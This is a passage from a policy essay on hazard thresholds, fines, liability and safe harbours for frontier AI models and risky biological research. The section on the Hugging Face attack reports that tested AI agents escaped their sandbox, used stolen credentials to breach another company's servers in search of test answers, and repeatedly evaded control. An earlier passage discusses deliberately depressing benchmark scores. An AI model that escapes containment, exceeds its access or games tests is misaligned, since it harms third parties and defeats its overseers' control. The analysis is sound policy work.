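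California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The table compares the example with two real models, using their developers' published sizes, and with a larger invented one. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the calculation includes only those.

| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Over the EU line? | Over California's line? |
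|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Larger example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

California's main duties also depend on the $500 million revenue test. Affiliates' revenue counts towards it, and the law firm Steptoe thinks affiliates may include major investors, so a company cannot escape the duties simply by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. But an independent start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a model with more than 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework, because it has no sales yet. The revenue test spares small companies an expense, but it doesn't measure how hazardous their models are.

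The Californian rule is stricter than the European one in that a company meeting both of California's tests has no procedure for arguing that the rule should not apply to it. But both thresholds determine only whether a company has to assess its models. When it does the assessment, it has as much room as before to interpret the evidence in its own favour.

### Where compute misleads

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Some models now improve their answers by doing more calculation while in use, which training compute does not include. Better methods also produce more capability per operation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years later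 using about 1.25 × 10^24, far below the threshold.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, leaves a wider gap. Suppose a company spends 4.5 × 10^25 operations training a model with 500 billion parameters. It then uses that model to generate 1 trillion tokens of private text, which takes about 1 × 10^24 operations. Finally, it trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The smaller model's official total is 2.8 × 10^24, because the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the parent. The presumption therefore does not apply to the smaller model, even though it may have learned much of what its parent can do.

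CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to the whole approach of using compute thresholds because it departs from the AI Act's original definition, which was technology-neutral and depended on how people use a system. The criticism is reasonable as a description of the law, but a definition that depends on context would again require the interpretation that the thresholds were meant to remove.

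### Thresholds based on what a model can do

An authority could instead presume a hazard from a test score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining scores from a basket of existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Their worked example scores more than 30 models on four benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, graduate-level science, difficult mathematics and programming. The weight for each benchmark comes from principal component analysis, a statistical method based on how the scores vary together. The authority picks a reference model, and a new model counts as highly capable if its combined score is at least as high as the reference model's. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference for illustration and left the real choice to the authority. To save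 money, a model that does badly on individual benchmarks would not have to take the rest.

This threshold differs from the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks because the authority sets the tests and the cutoff score. It also differs from a compute threshold, since a distilled model that performs well would get the higher rating however little compute went into it. But nobody can measure the score until the model exists, so a regulator gets less warning.

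The main weakness is that a developer can lower its model's scores through careless testing, whereas it can misstate compute only by falsifying records. Suppose the reference model averages 67.5 across the four benchmarks. A new model averages 74 when competent testers run it, but only 66 when it is given poor instructions and no time to reason, so it gets the lower rating. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise this danger and propose measures against deliberate underperformance, a standard procedure for running the tests and possibly some private benchmarks.

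General ability is also only a rough guide to any particular danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that an assessor would learn little about a model's ability in biology from coding tests. A presumption about biological weapons would need its own test, and researchers have built candidates. In 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners published a test on practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. If regulators had presumed a hazard whenever a model beat the experts, o3 would have received the higher rating by default, and OpenAI would have had to explain why good answers on paper did not amount to help in a laboratory.

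### How biologists moved away from lists

American biosecurity rules began with lists. Congress ordered the first list of select agents in 1996, after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order. A list is about as clear as a rule can be. A safety officer can check it against the laboratory's inventory, and an investigator who keeps an unregistered vial of a listed agent cannot defend it as a difference of scientific opinion.

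The dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 listed 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu, and seven experimental effects, such as making an agent more harmful. Research had to involve a listed agent and produce a listed effect before anyone considered whether it was "of concern". That decision still required judgement, but most laboratories never had to make it, because they could see at once that they had none of the 15 agents.

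The government kept the list short on purpose. The White House science office (OSTP) received 18 comments on whether to widen the policy, according to its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). Eleven favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured a wider one. One commenter suggested dropping the agent list and reviewing any research with one of the seven effects. The office kept the 15 agents because reviewing dual-use research would be new to many institutions, and promised to reconsider after some experience.

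The list was weak because dangerous work could involve an agent that was not on it. Neither the SARS nor the MERS coronavirus was among the 15. In 2018 Canadian researchers published how they had rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered. Critics said the work showed others how to recreate smallpox. The American list included smallpox but not horsepox, so an American laboratory could have done the same experiment without triggering the policy.

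In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) issued a policy that tried to combine the benefits of both approaches. Category 1 used a much longer list of agents. Category 2 covered work that someone could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, even if the starting organism had no such potential. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, a day after President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

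The July 2026 policy dropped the list of agents, as the lone commenter had proposed in 2013. One of its seven outcomes is the recreation of an extinct agent, so a horsepox experiment would now at least raise the question of whether the policy applies. Institutions can no longer rely on checking their inventory. They have to ask experts what an experiment is likely to produce, and scientists have complained that the definitions are vague. An investigator who wants the lower rating may now get it by confidently forecasting that none of the seven outcomes is likely, without having to hide a vial as under the old rule.

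Agencies could recover some of the lost clarity without going back to a closed list. Their guidance could name a few experiments, such as passing bird flu repeatedly between mammals, that count as potential DGOF unless the investigator shows otherwise. A laboratory doing one of these experiments could not sign a negative attestation merely because it was optimistic about the outcome. The general definition would cover everything else, so laboratories working with unlisted organisms would still have to consider the possible outcomes of their experiments.

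### Bunching just below the line

A sharp threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Economists detect this kind of avoidance by plotting the number of firms at each size. Without a threshold, the number should fall smoothly as firms get larger. If firms are avoiding a threshold, they cluster just below it and leave a gap just above, a pattern known as bunching.

France is the best-known case. Many of its labour rules begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that the number of firms bulged just below 50 employees and then dropped sharply. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

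Some of those firms had probably not stayed small. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, of the French statistics office, found in 2010 that the break at 50 employees was much weaker in payroll records than in the figures firms gave in their tax returns. Even a headcount can be misreported, and detecting this required a second set of records.

A Spanish study is closer to the problem of hazard ratings because the threshold there brings more scrutiny instead of more rules. In Spain, a special tax unit closely monitors firms with more than €6 million in revenue. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms bunched below that figure, especially in industries whose sales leave a good paper trail. Close monitoring works best in those industries, so their firms have the most to gain by avoiding it.

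There is no comparable evidence about AI. Few developers train models near the thresholds, and most keep their compute figures private. Erben and colleagues note that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute set by the European threshold, but American export controls had limited the company's access to chips, which gave it reason enough to use less compute. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in the following months. Many developers evidently do not consider the threshold worth avoiding, though the Commission could not yet fine anyone at that time.

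A leading company also has little room to bunch just below the threshold. If its next model needs 50 times the threshold to compete, it will not train one below the threshold to save paperwork. The temptation is greatest for companies a little behind the frontier, which can use distillation and better methods to build a strong model just under the threshold. Some avoidance is harmless or even welcome. A virologist who drops a named experiment to escape the presumption has served the rule's purpose, but an AI company that trains a smaller model has done so only if that model is actually less dangerous.

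### Closing the gaps and moving the line

The Commission's guidelines contain several rules against avoiding the threshold. A company cannot divide training into stages and call each stage a new model, because everything it does after the start of the main training run belongs to the same model. If it merges existing models, it must add up their compute. The exemption for distillation is the obvious rule to tighten. The Commission could require a company to count some of the parent model's compute, or at least to report the parent model and submit the smaller model's test results.

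Regulators can also reduce what a company gains by stopping just below the threshold. They could require every company above, say, half the threshold to report its compute and the records behind it, and audit a random sample of those reports. The company with the 9 × 10^24 model would then face some scrutiny even if it stayed below the threshold. It would also have a second set of records to keep consistent, like the French firms with their payrolls.

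Another remedy is to combine triggers, though the way a law joins them matters. California requires both high compute and high revenue, and the old dual-use policies required both a listed agent and a listed effect. Such rules exempt a developer that meets only one of the two tests. The AI Act joins its tests with "or", so a model under 10^25 operations can still enter the systemic-risk class if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the factors, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and compute. A provider must wait six months to request a reassessment and must give new reasons.

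Designation closes the gap for distilled models in principle, but the Commission has to notice the model and make the case for designating it, which puts the burden back on the regulator. A score trigger of the kind Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would return that burden to the developer. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another possible trigger, the number of people who use a model. That number is easy to count and may be a good guide to risks that grow with the audience, such as manipulation, but not to weapons risks, where a single skilled user could be enough.

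Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for adjusting the compute threshold as technology changes and adding capability benchmarks. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. In California, the state technology department recommends updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

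According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold for "systemic" AI models to relieve their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April, the Commission had still not committed to a new figure.

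The delay partly reflects a conflict over whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise as companies spend more on training, but catching every model above a fixed level of danger requires lowering it as methods improve, by about two-thirds a year on Ho and colleagues' estimate. Since one threshold cannot do both, a regulator could let it rise with the frontier and use separate tests for particular hazards, such as help with biological weapons, to catch the smaller models that fall below it.

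## The case for penalties and liability

A countable threshold makes a false rating easier to prove, but proof deters nobody if the punishment is lighter than the burden of an honest rating. Supporters of penalties want to raise S, the total sanction, until the expected penalty for under-classification outweighs the benefit. They can do this cheaply because a legislature can make a fine ten times larger by changing one number, whereas ten times as many inspections need roughly ten times as many inspectors.

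### Becker's arithmetic

The argument for penalties comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a choice in which people compare what they gain with what they expect to lose. To deter a falsely low hazard rating, the sanction must exceed the cost of the higher rating divided by the chance of punishment. If regulators catch and punish one false rating in ten, the sanction must be more than ten times the cost avoided.

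Becker usually aimed to do more than remove the offender's gain. He wanted offenders to pay, on average, for the harm they cause, which requires a fine equal to the harm divided by p, the probability of punishment. For the hypothetical AI company, with its 5 percent chance of punishment, a fine above $400 million removes the gain from under-classifying. If the missing safeguards cause an expected $200 million of harm to other people, Becker's fine would be $4 billion. Regulators seldom know how much harm a wrong hazard rating causes, so a fine that only removes the gain is more practical.

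Very large fines may not make up for rare inspections, although combining the two is the cheapest policy in theory. A university or a start-up cannot pay more than it owns, so a fine above that amount adds no deterrence. Officials also hesitate to ruin an institution over one false form, so p may fall as S rises. People seem to respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of research on crime.

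Evidence from factory inspections is more relevant here than evidence from street crime. Wayne Gray and John Scholz found in 1993 that when American safety inspectors visited a plant and imposed a fine, injuries there fell by about 22 percent over the next few years. Visits without a fine had little effect. The fines were mostly small, so the money alone can't explain the change. Gray and John Mendeloff later found that the effect had almost vanished by the 1990s, for reasons that are still unclear.

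### What a biologist can lose

Under the United States Government policy of July 2026, an agency may revoke an investigator's federal funding and bar them from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The policy gives "the deliberate issuance of false negative attestation" as an example of conduct that could lead to these penalties.

A separate rule covers dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research that arises unexpectedly. The investigator must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. The same penalties apply to "failure to recognize and report" such research, and this rule does not include the word "deliberate". An agency could therefore punish an investigator who never ran the assay that would have exposed the danger.

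A grant holder's violation could also put the employer's funding at risk. By mid-January 2027, agencies should include a term in every life-sciences award saying that they may treat such a violation as the employer's own, which could let them cut off funding to the whole university. Institutions with no federal funding are only warned that ignoring the policy may affect their eligibility later.

In an illustrative case, an honest DGOF rating would cost a university a $3 million grant. The federal review body may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations. If it audits the full 25 percent and half of its audits of false attestations succeed, the chance of detection is 12.5 percent. To deter a false attestation, the sanction must therefore exceed $3 million divided by 0.125, or $24 million. Taking back the grant would be a $3 million sanction, and adding a five-year ban on an investigator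 who would otherwise have won $1 million a year would raise the total to only $8 million.

A five-year ban on a university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-sciences funding would cost it $1 billion, and even a 1 percent chance of that loss outweighs the grant. The threat of a ban therefore gives the university a strong reason to check what its investigators sign, but also a reason to forbid ordinary experiments that somebody might later call DGOF.

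Universities have to take the threat of a ban seriously, even though an agency might hesitate to impose one. The policy leaves the penalty to the agency's discretion, and a ban on a large university would stop hundreds of unrelated projects, some of them on cancer. But in 2025 the administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard in a different dispute. A federal judge later ruled the freeze unlawful.

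The policy also makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the federal government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and insiders can sue on the government's behalf. Award recipients will have to confirm that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which the government must prove in such a case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that calling a requirement material is not enough to prove that it is, because courts also consider whether the government would really have refused to pay. Agencies would have a good argument that they would have refused, since they are barred from funding DGOF research at all.

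Triple damages under the False Claims Act on the $3 million grant come to $9 million. The investigator's ban brings the total to $14 million, still below the $24 million needed. The Act may matter more for its definition of "knowingly", which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An investigator who avoids the obvious test and then signs a negative attestation can't safely claim not to have known.

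### Texas A&M and the select agent rules

Laboratories that hold the most dangerous listed pathogens face fines as well as funding bans. Congress capped the fine for each violation of the select agent rules at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, and the government has since raised both caps for inflation.

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after helping to clean a chamber used to expose mice to the bacterium that causes it. The rules required the university to report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it did not. It also did not report blood tests suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, uncovered both failures through public-records requests and published the story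 in 2007. CDC inspectors then found further violations and suspended all the university's select agent research. In February 2008 the university paid $1 million to settle the case, then a record for the select agent program.

Texas A&M hid accidents rather than falsifying a rating, but the incentives are the same. Detection took more than a year and depended on one persistent outsider. The suspension probably hurt more than the fine because it also stopped work in laboratories that had done nothing wrong.

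Other institutions seem to have noticed the penalty. Richard Henkel and colleagues at the CDC counted 16 reports of lost or released select agents in 2004 and 269 in 2010. The agency had also clarified what laboratories must report, so the penalty can't explain the whole increase. At the least, the largest fine in the program's history did not deter laboratories from reporting.

### What an AI company can lose

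Article 80(7) of the EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a penalty for under-classification itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 80*, a national authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to doubt the provider's claim that the system is not high-risk. If the authority finds that the claim was wrong, it sets a deadline for meeting the rules, and a provider that meets the deadline pays no fine for the mistake. Under paragraph 7, however, a provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the requirements can be fined even if it meets the deadline. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

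A provider that can pass off a false rating as a mistake therefore risks little more than having to comply late. The rule also has no effect yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements that a provider might circumvent. For listed uses, such as hiring software, these now start on 2 December 2027.

Frontier models come under a different article, Article 101, which has been in force since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently break the rules, including by supplying misleading information. Because negligence is enough, the Commission does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive it.

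California's Senate Bill 53 caps penalties at a much lower $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. A company can be penalized for making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to follow its own safety framework, or failing to publish a document or report an incident as required. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

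The following cases are illustrative and treat the maximum fine as the whole sanction.

| Case | Cost of the higher rating (C) | Already fixed | What deterrence requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, one violation of SB 53 | $20 million | Sanction of at most $1 million | Impossible, even if punishment is certain |
| AI company with $50 billion turnover, EU maximum of 3 percent | $20 million | Sanction of at most $1.5 billion | A chance of punishment above 1.3 percent |
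| University risking a grant | $3 million | 12.5 percent chance of detection | A sanction above $24 million |

Even if punishment were certain, California would need to prove more than 20 separate violations to take away the saving in the first case. The European maximum is much larger, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. The EU's data-protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, and the €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1 percent. If the Commission imposed a tenth of its maximum on the AI company in the table, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 13 percent for the expected fine to exceed the saving.

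A $20 million saving is also tiny for a company of that size. If a two-month delay to its main product cost it $800 million in profit, even a fine of the full 3 percent of turnover would deter the company only if the chance of punishment were above 53 percent. A fine tied to turnover grows with the company, but so does the profit lost by waiting while competitors sell.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of that cost, or 30 percent for later violations. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill's successor, SB 53, became law only after losing its liability provisions, which the technology industry had lobbied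 against.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were running in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was through an internal service that fetched software packages. They exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then moved through the company's research network to a computer connected to the internet. They had inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test, and they used stolen credentials to break into its servers.

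Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. About 700 agents, copies of the models working through tasks on their own, took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets.

The episode shows how a hazard scale can leave a gap even when a company applies it correctly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. A model below that level can still be dangerous enough to attack another company, yet the framework requires little protection during the test that would reveal the danger.

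### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and the evaluator METR conducted its own. At the end of September, Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

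California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew or should have known they could escape, and that for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had strict controls.

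The allegation that matters most for honest classification is Bonta's claim that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. He also claims that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

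OpenAI replies that Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an extensive and open effort to understand what happened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Smalley (2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*) quotes a longer list of the company's efforts: a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to the affected organisations, stronger safeguards across its research systems, and a framework for identifying and disclosing more such behaviour. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

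Bonta sued under two old, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants the judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money it improperly obtained and give up any profits from the alleged practices. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

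If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, but a different way of counting could change that greatly. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer-protection laws, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 misleading marketing messages. Bonta's claim that OpenAI deceived its users could therefore lead to far larger penalties than his claims about the escapes.

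By Becker's reasoning, making a company surrender exactly what it gained from a violation is not enough to deter it. A company that pays back its gain only when caught still comes out ahead on average, so a court has to add to that amount to account for the violations nobody discovers.

### Why the new law was little use

SB 53 requires a large AI developer to notify the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". KQED reports that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the attack under SB 53. Even if it had been required to report, the maximum penalty for not doing so would have been $1 million.

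That probably explains much of Bonta's choice of laws. A nuisance claim does not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, and a judge who finds a nuisance can order the company to end it. SB 53 might still have helped him, because it penalises a company for breaking its published framework, but he would have had to show that the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of that framework.

The exclusion for evaluations is sensible because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every success would have a reason to provoke less of it. But the exclusion should cover only what a model does inside the sandbox, such as writing an attack as part of a test. A model that breaks into another company's servers has caused an incident, even if it did so during an evaluation.

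The state senator who wrote SB 53 and OpenAI, which had opposed it, now both want more from the law. The senator, Scott Wiener, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), requesting that it "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

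### Europe's planned investigations

The larger European fines may soon have their first test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The companies have a serious defence. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A company could say that it did not intend to test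 its models outside a laboratory, since they were supposed to stay in the sandbox.

The Commission can answer that a company with a systemic-risk model on sale has to manage that model's risks throughout its life, including while it tests new versions. If the companies win, the 3 percent fine will not apply to the period when they find out how hazardous a model is. In addition, the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine.

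### Charging for the risk in advance

A developer pays a fine after someone has proved a violation, but would pay an insurance premium beforehand, in an amount based on an outsider's estimate of the risk. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes requiring laboratories that do dangerous biological research to buy liability insurance and include the premium in their grant applications. Reviewers would then compare a project's scientific merit with its full cost to society.

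Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing an escape that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, and an insurer would charge at least that. If better equipment cut the chance by 90 percent, the premium could fall to about $50,000. The investigator can save money by making the work safer, but not by calling it ordinary, because the insurer bases the premium on the experiment itself. Misleading the insurer is also risky, since insurers can generally refuse to pay if a customer misstated an important fact.

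The law would first have to make laboratories liable. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright research site in England through badly maintained drains. Farquhar and colleagues note that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest making laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence, as the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did for operators of nuclear plants.

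Compulsory insurance also addresses the problem of "judgment-proof" developers, meaning those who could never pay for the damage they might do. Many universities self-insure. A university with $2 billion in assets would lose everything in a $5 billion accident, so a $50 billion accident would cost it no more. An insurer with more assets has a reason to care about the difference.

Liability works badly when someone misuses published research. If a terrorist followed a recipe in a scientific paper, a court would struggle to decide how much the paper's authors owed. For these risks, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a public body instead estimate the risk and collect a charge, whether or not anyone could later prove who was responsible. But the body would lack an insurer's profit motive to estimate the risk accurately, and scientists would lobby it.

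Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments could limit paperwork by applying the scheme only to the most worrying category, such as the gain-of-function research that the United States had stopped funding at the time. This would undo the scheme's main benefit for classification, because the premium would become another cost of the higher rating, which an investigator could avoid by claiming the lower one. Insurers or officials have to assess projects outside that category as well as those in it if the price is to reflect the risk. They could keep this affordable by setting one price for each broad type of experiment, which Farquhar and colleagues also suggest.

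AI companies have no comparable scheme. A new EU directive holds software makers liable for harm from defective products, even without proof that they were at fault. But it covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not help someone harmed by an internal test.

### Fines can make ignorance cheaper than knowledge

The same arithmetic that supports penalties also shows their worst side effect, which is that they can discourage testing. Before testing its model, the invented AI company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a thorough test would reveal a serious hazard. If it can hide the bad news at an expected cost of $5 million, running the test costs it $1.5 million on average (30 percent of $5 million), plus the price of the test itself. If the legislature raises the fine enough to stop the company from lying, bad news forces it to accept the higher rating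 at a cost of $20 million, and the $1.5 million average rises to $6 million. If the fine applies only to deliberate lies, the company can avoid that cost by not testing.

The obvious fix is to punish a developer for missing what a competent test would have found. The Commission's power to fine for negligence does this, as do the False Claims Act's rule on deliberate ignorance and the American penalty for failing to recognise DGOF research. This approach requires the regulator to define a competent test. It also means that anyone who discovers a mistake late risks punishment for reporting it. An investigator who reports in March that a virus became more transmissible in January gives the agency proof that they failed to recognise it in February. Many regulators soften this by reducing fines for those who report themselves.

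Farquhar and colleagues see the same danger in insurance. If premiums jump after every accident report, laboratories will report fewer accidents, and everyone will learn less from the accidents that happen. They suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of recent reports.

Events in AI partly support the objection. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The Commission now reportedly plans to investigate those two companies, and rivals may conclude that not disclosing failures is safer. But part of California's case is that OpenAI disclosed too little, and OpenAI would not face that accusation if it had published all 80 incidents.

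### Proving what the developer intended

Lawyers find it hard to show that a wrong rating was a lie. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and that this one could not. OpenAI based that conclusion on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and some safety researchers disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework.

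A prosecutor would not need to prove intent in such a case, because SB 53 penalises any failure to follow the framework. But the company wrote the framework, and a judge may accept any reasonable reading of it. Article 80(7) is harder to enforce, because the authority must show why the provider chose the wrong class, and a company with a good lawyer will have many plausible reasons on file.

In *SuperValu*, a 2023 case about drug prices, the US Supreme Court held that a company accused under the False Claims Act must be judged by what it believed when it made the claim, not by a reasonable reading of the rules that it thought of afterwards. An investigator who wrote to a colleague that an experiment was "obviously gain-of-function" and then signed an attestation that it wasn't would therefore be in legal trouble, however vague the definition. Without such a message, the government would probably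 lose, and people who know the rule will write fewer such messages.

### Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened

Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of laboratory pandemics or AI catastrophes. Experts don't agree even roughly on the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of work on dangerous, transmissible flu in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose own experiments were at issue, replied that a pandemic would occur less than once in 33 billion years. If a pandemic did $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be at least $1 billion a year on the first estimate and at most about $300 a year on the second.

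Farquhar and colleagues answer that insurers already sell cover against terrorism and cyberattacks, which are also hard to predict, and that an open estimate is better than a hidden one. Governments could subsidise the first risk models. Farquhar and colleagues concede that no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so the law would need to cap liability and leave the rest to the state. The nuclear industry shows the weakness of a cap. Its operators must jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond their individual policies, but they do not have to set the money aside, and nobody charges them for damage above the limit. Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

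The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the cap in 2024. When an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Hugging Face's losses may be small, but a court could make OpenAI pay for the harm the same failure might have done to a hospital network or a power grid. The judge would need an estimate of that risk, and the experts on each side would probably disagree about it as widely as Lipsitch and Fouchier did. But the court would have a real failure to examine, unlike an insurer writing the first policy.

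## The case for protecting developers who rate their work cautiously

Fines are a poor way to influence a developer that is honestly unsure. Suppose the hypothetical AI company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its finished model belongs in the higher class. Rating it high costs the company $20 million either way. Rating it low costs $1.5 million on average, because the company pays only if the model is hazardous and a regulator proves it. A legislature would have to raise the fine from $100 million to about $1.3 billion to close that gap with fines alone, and the company might pay it for a mistake made in good faith.

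Supporters of safe harbours would instead lower C, the cost of the higher rating. They argue that a developer that rates high when unsure should not be worse off than one that rates low. A safe harbour is a legal promise to waive or reduce penalties for those who meet stated conditions. It could protect a developer whose caution later looks excessive and encourage one that rated too low to report and correct the mistake.

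### Three models rated high without proof

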